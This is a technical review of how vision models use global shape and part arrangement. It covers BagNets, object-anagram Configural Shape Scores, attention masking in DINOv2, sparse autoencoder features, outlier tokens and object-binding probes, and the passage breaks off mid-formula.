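High accuracy on ImageNet is poor evidence that a model recognises whole objects, because BagNets can classify many of its photographs correctly without access to global shape. These networks, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, resemble ResNet-50, but each feature receives input only from a small window, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The network adds up the evidence from all the windows, regardless of their position. In tests by Doshi and colleagues, the version with 33-pixel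 windows classified 61.28% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the version with 9-pixel windows 41.38%.

Some tests of global shape use silhouettes, which remove texture and interior detail. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses filled silhouettes with 16 possible answers and compares models with ten human observers. But a model could name a silhouette from a local part of its outline. Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025) note in *Learning Object Focused Attention* that a rabbit's ears alone may be enough to identify it.

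Baker and Elder (2022) tried to separate the parts of a silhouette from their arrangement. They cut silhouettes in half along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half and rejoined the two halves. This preserves most of the outline's local pieces but changes the overall figure, so a model that uses the whole figure should find it harder to recognise. Baker and Elder concluded that deep networks "fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception". Doshi and colleagues object that flipping half of a symmetric shape changes nothing, and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration. The join can also create new corners in the outline, which a model might respond to.

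### One set of pieces, two animals

Object anagrams measure holistic shape without breaking up the figure. Doshi and colleagues generate pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, arranged in a 4 × 4 grid. One order depicts an intact wolf, for example, and another depicts an intact elephant. A model has to name both animals.

The pieces come from a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly removing some of the noise it predicts. A text prompt steers the prediction towards the desired subject. To make one set of pieces serve two subjects, Doshi and colleagues adapted a technique for visual illusions by Geng, Park and Owens (2024):

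1. Choose two animals and a random rearrangement $\Pi$ of the 16 squares.
2. Predict the noise in the current image $z$ with a prompt $c_1$ for the first animal.
3. Rearrange the squares and predict the noise again with a prompt $c_2$ for the second animal.
4. Return the second prediction to the original order, combine it with the first and remove some of the predicted noise.
5. Repeat until the image is clean.

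If $\epsilon_\theta$ is the diffusion model's noise prediction, the combined prediction is

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z, c_1) + \Pi^{-1}\big(\epsilon_\theta(\Pi(z), c_2)\big).$$

Every step therefore moves the same pixels towards a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. A piece may end up as part of the wolf's muzzle and part of the elephant's leg. The process first produces a 64 × 64 pixel image, which a second round of diffusion enlarges to 256 × 256. Both prompts ask for simple black paint on a grey background, which makes it easier for one piece to fit both animals.

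The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs for which the model $f$ names both images correctly. For $N$ pairs with images $x_i^{(1)}, x_i^{(2)}$ and labels $y_i^{(1)}, y_i^{(2)}$,

$$\mathrm{CSS}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\big).$$

The nine categories are bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. A model that guesses at random gets both images right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%.

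CSS counts a pair only if the model gets both images right, so a model that ignored arrangement completely would score zero. It would give the same answer to both images of a pair, though it could still reach 50% accuracy by being right about one image in every pair. Weakening a model's response to texture cannot by itself raise the score, because the texture is the same in both images.

Doshi and colleagues crop each image to its central 224 × 224 pixels before testing, which makes the match between the images slightly inexact. A piece at the border loses a strip 16 pixels wide, a quarter of its width, while the same piece may be complete in the other image. Much of what the crop removes is probably grey background, so the crop is unlikely to explain large differences between models.

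### How 86 models scored

The main set has 72 pairs. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models on it, including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids. Most models choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers gave each animal the score of its highest-scoring class and counted the animal with the highest score as the model's answer. The table shows some of the models' scores next to their accuracy on ImageNet.

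| Model | CSS | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 2.78% | 41.38% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | 1.38% | 55.08% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 5.5% | 61.28% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 23.61% | 76.35% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.11% | 84.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.78% | 74.96% |

SigLIP, like CLIP, learns to match images with text. Its ViT-B/16 solved 56 of the 72 pairs, while the ViT-B/16 trained with labels solved 17, even though both are transformers of the same type with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. ResNet-50 solved 12. EVA-CLIP G/14, a much larger model that also learned from images and text, solved 56.

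For a human comparison, Doshi and colleagues showed each participant all 144 images in random order. Each image appeared for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of visual noise, and the participant then chose among nine icons. The best models approach the human score, but Doshi and colleagues describe it as an approximate baseline from a small laboratory experiment, so it cannot be used to determine whether any model equals human shape recognition.

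A decomposition into a list of parts might describe fairly well how ResNet-50 recognises the animals in these pairs. It would be incomplete for DINOv2, which distinguishes the images in most pairs even though their pieces are identical. A later section covers whether sparse autoencoder features preserve that ability.

With only 72 pairs, chance alone could shift a middling score by about ten percentage points in either direction. The gap between the two ViT-B/16 models is far larger than that, but the gap between DINOv2 and SigLIP is less certain. Doshi and colleagues later generated 1,440 pairs and tested all 86 models again. The old and new scores correlated at 0.99, so the ranking does not depend on which pairs the generator produced.

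CSS and shape bias had a correlation of 0.64 across the models, which means that either score accounts for only about 41% of the variance in the other. The shape bias in this comparison was already a corrected version,

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}}\times\sqrt{\frac{n_s}{\text{number of images}}},$$

which also rewards getting more shapes right. It separates the two models in Kim and colleagues' example, with a score of 0.25 for the weak one and 0.80 for the strong one. Even after this correction, the two measures often disagree. Training on stylized images, training against adversarial perturbations and keeping only the most active neurons in each layer all increased shape bias, but improved CSS little or not at all.

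CSS also predicted performance on other tests better than shape bias did. The correlation with robustness to image noise was 0.81 for CSS and 0.62 for shape bias. On a test of whether models classify by the object or the background, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.32. These results suggest that CSS measures something useful beyond anagrams, although generally stronger models may do better on all these tests for unrelated reasons.

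### Training and position encoding

Doshi and colleagues suggest that models learn to use arrangement when their training links local views to global ones. DINOv2 trains a network given small crops of an image to match the output of another network given larger crops. Models trained with captions often have to match a crop with a description of the whole picture. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in missing pixels, which Doshi and colleagues consider too local a task to have the same effect.

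The pattern fits the ranking, but the models also differ in training data and other settings, so the comparison is not a controlled test of the training objective. How a transformer encodes position also seems to matter. The standard ViT-B/16 uses learned position embeddings, while relative encodings make the attention between two patches depend on the distance and direction between them. Rotary position embedding, a relative encoding, does this by rotating the queries and keys through angles that depend on their positions.

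Among ViT-B/16 models trained with labels, the standard version had a CSS of 23.61%, compared with 38.89% for a version with a simple relative position encoding and 51.38% for one with rotary embeddings. A variant that combined mixed rotary embeddings with absolute ones reached 52.77%. The gains are due to the encoding only to the extent that the models were otherwise trained similarly.

These results also qualify the claim in *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same work, that vision transformers trained with labels fail at configural shape. A score above 50% is well below SigLIP's but over forty times chance.

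### From pieces to categories across the layers

CSS depends only on a model's answers. To find out where arrangement begins to matter inside the model, Doshi and colleagues compared the activations for three kinds of image pair, with 60 pairs of each kind:

- the same pieces forming different animals, as in an anagram
- different pieces forming different animals
- different pieces forming the same animal

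In EVA-CLIP, the early layers gave similar activations to images made of the same pieces, whatever the images depicted. Just past the middle of the network, activations for images of the same animal became more similar. By the last layers, activations for two anagram images were no more similar than those for two unrelated images of different animals. In ResNet-50, sharing pieces increased similarity more than depicting the same animal did, even in the last layer.

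Across all the models, those with a higher CSS tended to show a stronger influence of the animal's category in the last layer (correlation 0.80) and a weaker influence of the pieces (−0.70). Some of this agreement is almost guaranteed, because a model that names both images correctly has to produce different outputs for them. The comparison is most useful for showing where in the network the influence shifts from the pieces to the category. A researcher who decomposed only an early layer of EVA-CLIP would be studying activations in which the pieces still have more influence.

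### Restricting attention by distance

Disabling attention between patches at certain distances tests which exchanges between patches a transformer depends on. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14 without retraining it, one block at a time (a block is an attention layer and its MLP).

In the "attend inside" condition, each patch could attend only to patches within a radius of 1 or 2 steps along rows and columns. A radius of 1 covers at most 5 patches, including the patch itself, and a radius of 2 covers at most 13. In the "attend outside" condition, each patch could attend only to patches beyond the radius. The class token could always attend to everything. The researchers then measured CSS and how much the class token differed from its normal state.

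Restricting attention to patches inside the radius changed the class token and sharply lowered CSS when the mask was in a middle block. The same mask had much less effect in early or late blocks. Restricting attention to patches outside the radius had little or no effect in any block. Raghu and colleagues found that some attention heads already draw on distant patches in the lowest layers, but this experiment suggests that the exchanges between patches that matter most for recognising the anagrams happen later.

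The distances fit the size of the puzzle pieces. Each piece is 64 pixels wide, or between four and five DINOv2 patches, so a patch that can attend only two patches away receives most of its information from its own piece. Information about how the pieces relate must come from farther away. Doshi and colleagues propose that early blocks process patches locally, middle blocks revise each patch's representation using distant patches, and late blocks collect the results. Circuit methods leave out the middle step when they treat attention as a black box.

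Doshi and colleagues describe attention beyond two patches as both necessary and sufficient. They have good evidence that it is necessary, since the later blocks did not repair the damage from restricting attention in a single middle block. Sufficiency is harder to show this way, because when one block attends only to distant patches, the other eleven can still relate neighbouring ones.

The two masks also remove different amounts of input. With a radius of 2, "attend inside" removes at least 243 of the 256 patches from each patch's view, while "attend outside" removes at most 13. Part of the damage could come from removing so much input. A mask that left each patch with 13 distant patches would be a fairer comparison. A test on ordinary photographs would also help, because the mask might impair recognition in general and not only the use of arrangement.

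The same experiment on the ViT-B/16 trained with labels partly addresses this concern. Its class token depended less on long-range attention, although the masks removed a similar share of the patches. Its CSS is less informative because a score of 23.61% has little room to fall.

Masking one block may change a deep model too little, so Doshi and colleagues also blocked long-range attention in all blocks before or after a given point. They tested four sizes of DINOv2 and measured how far the final class token moved from its normal state. In every size, the middle blocks contributed most. *When Models See Wholes* adds that models with a high CSS keep information about patch positions intact into deeper layers, while attention enriches what each patch represents. The middle blocks would then have the information about position and content that they need to relate an ear to a head, though the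 abstract only outlines the evidence.

Which patches attend to each other may matter, as well as how far apart they are. Trivedy and colleagues added a training loss that encourages each patch to attend to patches of the same object class and to ignore the background. They report that, in a test with shuffled patches, models trained this way captured overall shape better than ordinary vision transformers. A long-range connection between two parts of a dog may therefore help where an equally long one from the dog to the grass does not.

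### Paint, animals and seams

The anagrams are paintings of nine kinds of animal in one style. A model could score badly because it has trouble with black paint on grey, even if it perceives shape well. Doshi and colleagues reply that even models with a low CSS classify single anagram images successfully, so style is probably not the main cause of failure. The larger set of 1,440 pairs doesn't test this further, since it comes from the same kind of generator. The results also don't show how models handle other objects, such as chairs or bicycles, or whether they relate the smaller parts within one piece.

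Models must also choose one of the nine animals, so a model can get credit for "elephant" even if it would call the image an umbrella with all 1,000 labels available. Kim and colleagues raise a similar objection to the restricted labels in cue-conflict tests. This problem matters less here, because the model still has to give different correct answers for the same pieces.

A more specific worry is that a model might recognise the animal from the seams between pieces alone. BagNets serve as a control for this because their windows can cover a stretch of seam but not the whole animal. They solved between one and four of the 72 pairs, while guessing would solve about one. Doshi and colleagues take this as ruling out a solution based on seams.

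It rules out a solution based on very small regions around the borders, provided that BagNets can recognise the painted animals. But their largest window is 33 pixels wide, about half the width of a piece. A feature 100 pixels wide could cover most of an ear on one piece and most of a forehead on the next. That junction might be enough to identify an elephant without any information about the legs or the back.

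Success on anagrams is therefore strong evidence that a model uses the arrangement of parts over more than a small neighbourhood, but weaker evidence that it uses the whole outline. Testing attention masks with radii between 3 patches and the full width of the image could show how much of the animal each patch must attend to before the score recovers.

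## Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

Doshi and colleagues' masking experiments suggest that the middle blocks of DINOv2 update each patch token with information from distant patches. If so, a feature's activation map may show where information ended up rather than where it came from.

A single attention layer can make a feature fire most strongly away from the image patch that caused it. Suppose a photograph shows a face in front of a blank wall, and the layer adds a "mouth" feature that no token had before. The value vector from the mouth patch contains 5 units of this feature, and the one from the wall patch contains none. The wall token attends to the mouth patch with a weight of 0.8, so it receives 4 units. The mouth token attends to its own patch with a weight of 0.3, so it receives 1.5. The feature's activation map therefore peaks on the wall, even though the feature came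 entirely from the mouth patch.

Even so, researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the images and regions where it is most active, as Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) note in *From Activation to Intervention*. This practice assumes that a token describes its own patch. *SAP-ViT* (2026), which introduces a transformer for medical images, warns against that assumption and adds a module that estimates which input patches supplied the context in an influential output token.

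### Tracing an activation back to the image

Han and colleagues looked for the causes of SAE activations in CLIP ViT-L/14, a model with 24 layers. They trained a Matryoshka SAE for each layer on 500 million ImageNet patches. For a given feature and image, they then estimated the effective receptive field in three steps:

1. Find the token where the feature is most active and take that activation as the score to explain.
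2. Divide the score among the inputs to the SAE's encoder according to how much each contributed.
3. Repeat the division layer by layer, following the attention connections, until the score reaches the patches of the original image.

In the wall example, the wall token would pass the score for "mouth" back to the mouth patch. Han and colleagues divided the score with AttnLRP and also tried three other methods, including plain gradients.

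They checked the results with an insertion test. Starting from a blank image, they added patches of the original one at a time, in order of estimated importance, and recorded how the feature's activation recovered. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on the full image. If the five patches that rank highest in the effective receptive field restore it to 8, and the five where the feature is most active restore it only to 2, the effective receptive field better identifies what makes the feature fire. The area under the recovery curve summarises the whole sequence.

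Effective receptive fields outperformed activation maps in this test, though only modestly for features that were active close to their cause. AttnLRP was the best of the methods tested for computing these fields. In a later study, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) write more cautiously that effective receptive fields "generally" do better, and that the test is a proxy for whether the chosen patches are sufficient to restore the activation. Other patches might also be sufficient, and a few patches on a blank canvas look unlike anything in the model's training data. The test also puts each patch back in its original place, so it cannot show whether the "roaring face" feature needs the eyes and nose in the right positions.

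A clear example is a feature that Han and colleagues named "Despair". In one image, its activation peaks on a patch of floor in the background, but its effective receptive field highlights spilled pills. They report that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. The name is an interpretation, and a handful of images cannot establish that the feature represents despair rather than, say, an overdose.

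Kim, Han and Kwak describe a feature in layer 22 that is most active on patches that seem to have nothing in common. Its effective receptive fields cover three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, which suggests that the feature represents the number three. Tracing can also show that a feature depends on less than its top images suggest. A feature in layer 20 is active in scenes with armoured knights, but its effective receptive field mostly covers the metal texture and structure of the armour.

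To estimate how common such mismatches are, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of every layer by hand. They called a feature non-local if its most active patches did not match its effective receptive field. Before layer 9, non-local features were rare, and all were active only on the class token. Their share then rose to a peak of about 14% at layer 22.

Even at that peak, most of the features were active roughly where their evidence was. But 14% is a loose estimate. With a sample of 100, chance could shift it by about seven percentage points in either direction, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. The first 100 features may also be unusual, because a Matryoshka SAE puts its broadest atoms first. And the check may have missed some features that depend on distant evidence. A feature that is active on a dog's ear but also depends on its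 tail could be counted as local, because the ear is part of its effective receptive field.

### Outlier tokens

Outlier tokens, the high-norm patch tokens that Darcet and colleagues discovered, are one reason a feature may fire far from its cause. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patch tokens had a norm above 150, while most of the others were below 100. Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on one token per image, chosen at random from either the outliers or the ordinary tokens. On a data set of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1% with an outlier token and 17.1% with an ordinary one. On ImageNet, the difference was much smaller, at 69.0% and 65.8%. When the task was to identify a token's own position, accuracy was 41.7% for ordinary tokens and 22.8% for outliers.

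*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* gives causal evidence that an outlier's location is largely arbitrary. In a CLIP model, the researchers took the roughly ten neurons that create the outliers, copied each neuron's highest activation to a token they chose, and set the neuron to zero at every other token. The outlier appeared at the chosen token, and they could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Switching these neurons off everywhere lowered ImageNet performance by about 20%, so the model depends on having outliers somewhere.

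In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about what outliers contain. They trained separate SAEs on the outlier tokens and the register tokens of small DINOv2 models. The register features seemed to represent objects and other high-level concepts, while the outlier features seemed to represent texture and background. Varma and colleagues therefore propose that outliers act as a "texture sink".

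The feature labels came from a language model that captioned the patches where each feature was most active. Outlier tokens usually sit on plain background, so the captions would mention background and texture regardless of what the tokens contained. A second check compared the features with CLIP's text concepts, and its results matched the labels, which gives them some independent support.

It is also unclear whether the small model has outliers in the original sense. Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms, a rule that selects tokens in any model, whether or not it has outliers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) likewise uses the top 2% in each model.

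Varma and colleagues also removed features and measured how much the model's representations changed. Removing the five most active register features lowered the similarity to the original representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for outlier features. But removing the five least active register features lowered it by 47.05%. The experiment shows that disturbing the registers changes the representations a lot, but not that the features with recognisable meanings are responsible.

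### Shifting the crop by one patch

Ro and colleagues found that outliers often jump to different patches when the image shifts slightly, and they used this instability to sort SAE features. In CLIP-B/16, shifting the image by one patch moved the class token's attention to outliers by an average of 5.4 patches, compared with 2.5 for its attention to other tokens. Part of the difference may arise because attention to outliers is concentrated on a few tokens, so a single jump moves much of it.

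Their Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) measures the same kind of movement for individual features:

1. Choose the five images on which the feature is most active.
2. Enlarge each image until it is one patch wider and taller than the model's input, and cut out two crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right.
3. Run both crops through the model and the SAE, and keep the feature's activation only for the patches that the crops share.
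4. Divide each of the two activation maps by its sum, so that each adds up to 1.
5. Measure how far the activation moved between the maps.

CLIP-B/16 divides an image into 14 × 14 patches, so the two crops share 13 × 13 patches with identical pixels. The crops differ only in the position embeddings of these shared patches and in their other 27 patches. The content of the shared patches therefore cannot explain a change in the feature's map.

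The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one map into the other if work is the amount of activation moved times the distance. If $M_1^{(m)}$ and $M_2^{(m)}$ are the two maps for image $m$, and the model has $p \times p$ patches, the score is

$$\mathrm{CDS} = \frac{1}{5\,(p-1)\sqrt{2}}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)}, M_2^{(m)}\big).$$

Dividing by $(p-1)\sqrt{2}$, the diagonal of the shared grid, makes scores comparable between models with different numbers of patches. Suppose that in every image, all of a feature's activation moves from one patch to another 3 columns and 4 rows away. The distance is 5, so the score in CLIP-B/16 is 5 / (13√2), or about 0.27. If only half of the activation moves, the score is about 0.14.

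Ro and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on the final layer of three CLIP models. Most features had low scores, but each histogram had separate peaks at higher values. The researchers set a threshold between these peaks and the main one. The third model in the table resembles the second but takes images 336 pixels wide instead of 224.

| Model | Features | Threshold | High-CDS features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
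| CLIP-B/16 | 24,576 | 0.14 | 7,247 | 29% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 32,768 | 0.20 | 4,881 | 15% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 32,768 | 0.13 | 10,445 | 32% |

The thresholds correspond to average movements of about 2.6 patches in the first model and 4.2 in the other two. The shares depend on the choice of thresholds, and each feature's score is based on only five images.

High-CDS features are active mainly on outlier tokens. In CLIP-B/16, their average activation was 83.45 on outlier tokens and 1.66 on other tokens. Low-CDS features averaged 10.39 on outlier tokens and 31.51 on other tokens. Ro and colleagues conclude that high-CDS features carry information about the whole image and low-CDS features carry local information. Earlier experiments on outliers make the conclusion about high-CDS features plausible, but the score only establishes that the features move.

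### Removing one group of features

To find out what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted its part of the SAE's reconstruction from every patch token. They then trained new linear models on the remaining activations for three tasks: ImageNet classification, based on the average of all patch tokens; segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, scored by mean intersection over union; and estimating the depth at each pixel, scored by the error in those estimates.

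| Model | Removed features | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | none | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.8841 |
| | high-CDS | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.8616 |
| | low-CDS | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.9481 |
| CLIP-L/14 | none | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.8029 |
| | high-CDS | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.7994 |
| | low-CDS | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.8878 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | none | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.8063 |
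| | high-CDS | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.7894 |
| | low-CDS | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.8825 |

The segmentation results fit the proposed division best. Removing the low-CDS features cut the score by 38 to 55%, while removing the high-CDS features changed it by less than one point. The pattern was the same in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT3, a transformer trained with labels. Features that stay in place evidently contain much of the information needed to label individual pixels. But the low-CDS group is also much larger, so removing a random group of the same size would be a useful control.

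The classification results are harder to explain. Removing high-CDS features raised accuracy in all three models, but it should have made the image's class harder to identify if those features summarise the whole image. Ro and colleagues suggest that the remaining representation is easier for a linear classifier to use. Outliers have very large norms and can dominate an average over patches, so weakening them may by itself improve accuracy.

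In CLIP-L/14-336px, removing the low-CDS features also raised accuracy, from 80.69% to 82.89%, a larger gain than from removing the high-CDS features. Because accuracy rose whichever group was removed, the test cannot show which group classification depends on. Ro and colleagues infer that high-CDS features may become more useful for classification in larger models or at higher resolution. In the other three model families, removing low-CDS features did tend to reduce accuracy less as the models grew, but removing high-CDS features still improved accuracy at every size.

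These experiments measure what a newly trained linear model can extract from the last layer's patch tokens, which CLIP does not use for its output. The depth test also left the class token intact and attached a copy of it to every patch, so information about the whole scene was available even without the high-CDS features. Ro and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for each entry, so differences of less than a percentage point are hard to interpret.

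CDS measures whether a feature's location is stable, not its reach. A feature that is always active on the mouth but depends on the eyes has long reach, yet its CDS would be close to zero because its map would hardly change between the two crops. A feature that is equally active on every patch of a foggy landscape would also score close to zero, because its map would be even in both crops.

A high score also doesn't show that a feature is sensitive to arrangement, because both crops show the same parts in the same order. For example, a feature that means "there is a dog somewhere" could be active on whichever background token is the outlier. Its score would be high because the outlier's position changes, but it might respond just as strongly to a dog cut into pieces and shuffled.

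### Features that are active everywhere except on the object

Some features have long reach even in models with registers, which largely lack outliers, so outliers cannot be the whole explanation. Fel and colleagues found examples in the DINOv2 dictionary of 32,000 atoms described earlier. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features was an "Elsewhere" feature, as they call it. Such a feature is active across much of the image but not on the animal, and only when the animal is present, so it is not simply a detector for grass or sky.

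Fel and colleagues tested this dependence with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image. They ran each image through the model under 8,000 different masks and recorded the feature's activation each time. If $f$ is the activation, $x$ the image and $m$ a random mask with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden locations, the importance of location $i$ is

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot m)\mid m_i = 1\big].$$

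This is the feature's average activation over the masks that leave location $i$ visible. If the average is 4 when the rabbit's head is visible and 2 when a tuft of grass is visible, the head matters more to the feature. For "Elsewhere" features, the animal was consistently the most important region, although the features were active around it. An activation map alone would have suggested that the model was using the background to recognise the rabbit.

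Fel and colleagues interpret these features as a kind of negation, meaning "the object exists, but this token is not part of it". The masks are good evidence that the features depend on the object, and the activation maps show that the features are inactive on the object itself. It is less certain that the model uses them as a negation, because attention may simply copy evidence of a rabbit to the surrounding tokens.

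Spreading evidence this way could be useful because the classifier uses the average of all patch tokens together with the class token. Fel and colleagues suggest that it would also preserve some evidence if something covered part of the object. But the ranking may exaggerate the importance of "Elsewhere" features, because it multiplies a feature's average activation by its weight in the classifier. A feature with strength 1 on 200 patches therefore counts as much as an equally weighted feature with strength 10 on 20 patches.

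"Elsewhere" features would probably have a low CDS, since a one-patch shift should leave most of the same background patches active. A CDS-based search for global features could therefore miss them, even though they reach across much of the image.

### Features with no location

Some features are not active on any patch. Fel and colleagues calculated each feature's "footprint", its average activation at each of the model's 261 tokens over 1.4 million images. They measured how evenly each footprint was spread using entropy, which ranges from 0 for a feature active on a single token to log 261 for one equally active on all of them.

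Hundreds of features were active only on the registers. Only one was active exclusively on the class token, and it was active in every image, so it seems to identify the token rather than describe the picture. The features on the registers appear to track lighting, motion blur, artistic style, lens effects and the patterns of light water produces. An activation map of only the patches would be blank for such features.

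Fel and colleagues named these features by examining the images that activate them, so the evidence for the names is weaker than the causal evidence for "Elsewhere" features. A direct test would be to blur a sharp photograph, or change its lighting, and check whether the matching feature responds. They did run such a test on features that help estimate depth, using five kinds of image manipulation, and found groups that respond to perspective lines, shadows, and changes in fine detail.

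### What top images leave unclear

A feature's location may not reveal what it represents, even if the feature is active exactly where its cause is. Gu and colleagues point out that two features can be active on the same patch of a bird's wing, one because of the patch's colour and the other because of its texture. They tested how well different kinds of evidence distinguish such cases. They gave examples for a feature to GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, and asked it which of two similar photographs activates the feature more.

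For features of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, on photographs of North American birds, choices based on the images that activated a feature most, with the active regions marked, were correct 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding images with low activation raised accuracy to 73.0%. Gu and colleagues then strengthened or weakened the feature inside the model and used a decoder to turn the changed patch tokens back into pictures. Adding these pictures as well raised accuracy to 74.8% on the bird photographs but lowered it from 76.9% to 76.2% on ImageNet.

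The features in this test were relatively easy to localise, because Gu and colleagues excluded any feature with more than 20% of its activation on the background. This filter would remove "Elsewhere" features. Top images would probably be a worse guide to "Elsewhere" features, because the marked regions would direct attention to the wrong part of the picture.

SAEs do find features that depend on distant parts of the image, and the evidence is strongest where researchers traced or masked the input instead of relying on activation maps. Top images and activation maps tend to hide this dependence, because they make the "Despair" feature appear to respond to a patch of floor and a feature that depends on a rabbit appear to respond to grass. It is still uncertain how many such features there are. The hand check found that up to 14% of features in a layer are active away from their cause, while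 CDS singled out 15 to 32% of a dictionary as features that move, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

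## Do the features encode how parts are arranged?

Effective receptive fields and masks show which patches matter to a feature, but not whether the arrangement of those patches matters. If each feature described only its own patch, the arrangement could not affect the result of pooling the features.

### Four patches in two orders

Suppose an image consists of four patches, which show an ear, an eye, a snout and plain fur. A dictionary with atoms for pointed shapes, dark spots and fur gives them the codes (2, 0, 1), (0, 3, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 3). A second image contains the same patches in a different order. The argument has four steps:

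1. Each patch's code depends only on the pixels in that patch, so rearranging the patches moves the codes without changing them.
2. Adding up the codes over all positions gives (2, 4, 6) for both images. Averages, maxima and counts of active patches are also identical, because none of them depends on order.
3. A classifier that receives only this pooled code has the same input for both images, so it gives them the same label.
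4. The two images of an anagram pair have different correct labels, so the classifier gets at least one of them wrong. Its Configural Shape Score (CSS) is zero.

If $z(p_i)$ is the code of patch $i$ and $\pi$ is any rearrangement, the second step says that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} z(p_{\pi(i)}) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} z(p_i).$$

BagNets nearly meet these conditions, and they rarely solve an anagram pair. DINOv2 solves most pairs, so at least one condition must fail in its activations.

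The first condition fails because attention means the ear token's code can change when the snout moves, and the pooled code may change with it. Researchers can also keep a separate code for each token instead of pooling, which preserves where each atom is active.

But keeping the codes separate may not be enough for the model. DINOv2 adds position embeddings only once, before the first layer. Its blocks don't use the order of the tokens, so later layers can use a patch's position only if the token's vector contains it. If an SAE reconstructs "ear" and "eye" correctly but loses their positions, and the tokens do not yet contain any context, the later layers would receive the same set of vectors for both images. The argument would then apply even without pooling. DINOv3 uses rotary position embeddings inside its attention layers, so it could still recover the arrangement.

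The argument therefore shows how a dictionary could lose information about how parts are arranged, but not that dictionaries for real transformers do. Whether they do depends on what the tokens contain and how much of it the codes preserve.

### Which patches belong together

To recognise an object from its parts, it helps to know which patches belong to it. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether transformers represent this. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to decide whether two patch tokens come from the same object in photographs from ADE20K, a data set with an outline for every object. On DINOv2-Large, the best probe was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different objects". It used tokens from about three quarters of the way through the network.

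Li and colleagues compared a linear probe with a quadratic one. If $x$ and $y$ are the two tokens, the probes compute

$$s_{\text{lin}}(x,y) = xw + yw + b, \qquad s_{\text{quad}}(x,y) = xWy^{\top} + b .$$

The linear probe scores each token separately and adds the scores, while the quadratic probe multiplies numbers from one token by numbers from the other. The quadratic probe was clearly better from the middle layers onward. Li and colleagues conclude that the model represents the relation in quadratic form, which would suit attention because it also multiplies pairs of tokens.

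But the linear probe would have struggled with any representation. Take two patches $x_1, x_2$ on a dog and two patches $y_1, y_2$ on a tree. Because the linear score is a sum,

$$s_{\text{lin}}(x_1,x_2) + s_{\text{lin}}(y_1,y_2) = s_{\text{lin}}(x_1,y_1) + s_{\text{lin}}(x_2,y_2).$$

The two same-object pairs therefore cannot both score above a threshold while the two mixed pairs score below it, so the linear probe's failure is weak evidence about how the model stores the relation. A more informative comparison is with probes that first assign each patch to an object or class and then compare the assignments. These also did worse than the quadratic probe, so the tokens contain information about grouping that such labels lose.

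The signal was weaker in other models. The best accuracy was 84.2% for a transformer trained with labels, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for a masked autoencoder. In the anagram results, by contrast, models trained with captions, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, did much better than a transformer trained with labels. The two studies used different models, but the mismatch suggests that grouping patches into objects and using their arrangement are separate abilities.

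Li and colleagues also tested whether DINOv2 uses the signal. At layer 18 of 24, they took the part of each token their probe had identified as binding information and shuffled it among the patches of an image. They then trained new segmentation heads on the altered tokens. The score for separating individual objects fell from 35.14% to 28.19%, and the score for labelling regions by class fell from 44.14% to 39.20%. When they instead gave all patches of an object the same average binding vector, the score for individual objects rose to 37.02%. The shuffled part clearly contains useful information. Shuffling an equally large part chosen at random would show whether the damage is specific to binding. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

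The signal is also weakest over the distances that matter most for a whole object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained similar probes and grouped the pairs by distance. For objects covering at least 64 patches in DINOv3, the probability of binding two patches of the same object fell from 0.74 when they were less than 3 patches apart to 0.50 when they were 22 to 32 apart. Singal describes the decline with the formula

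$$P(\text{same}\mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c,$$

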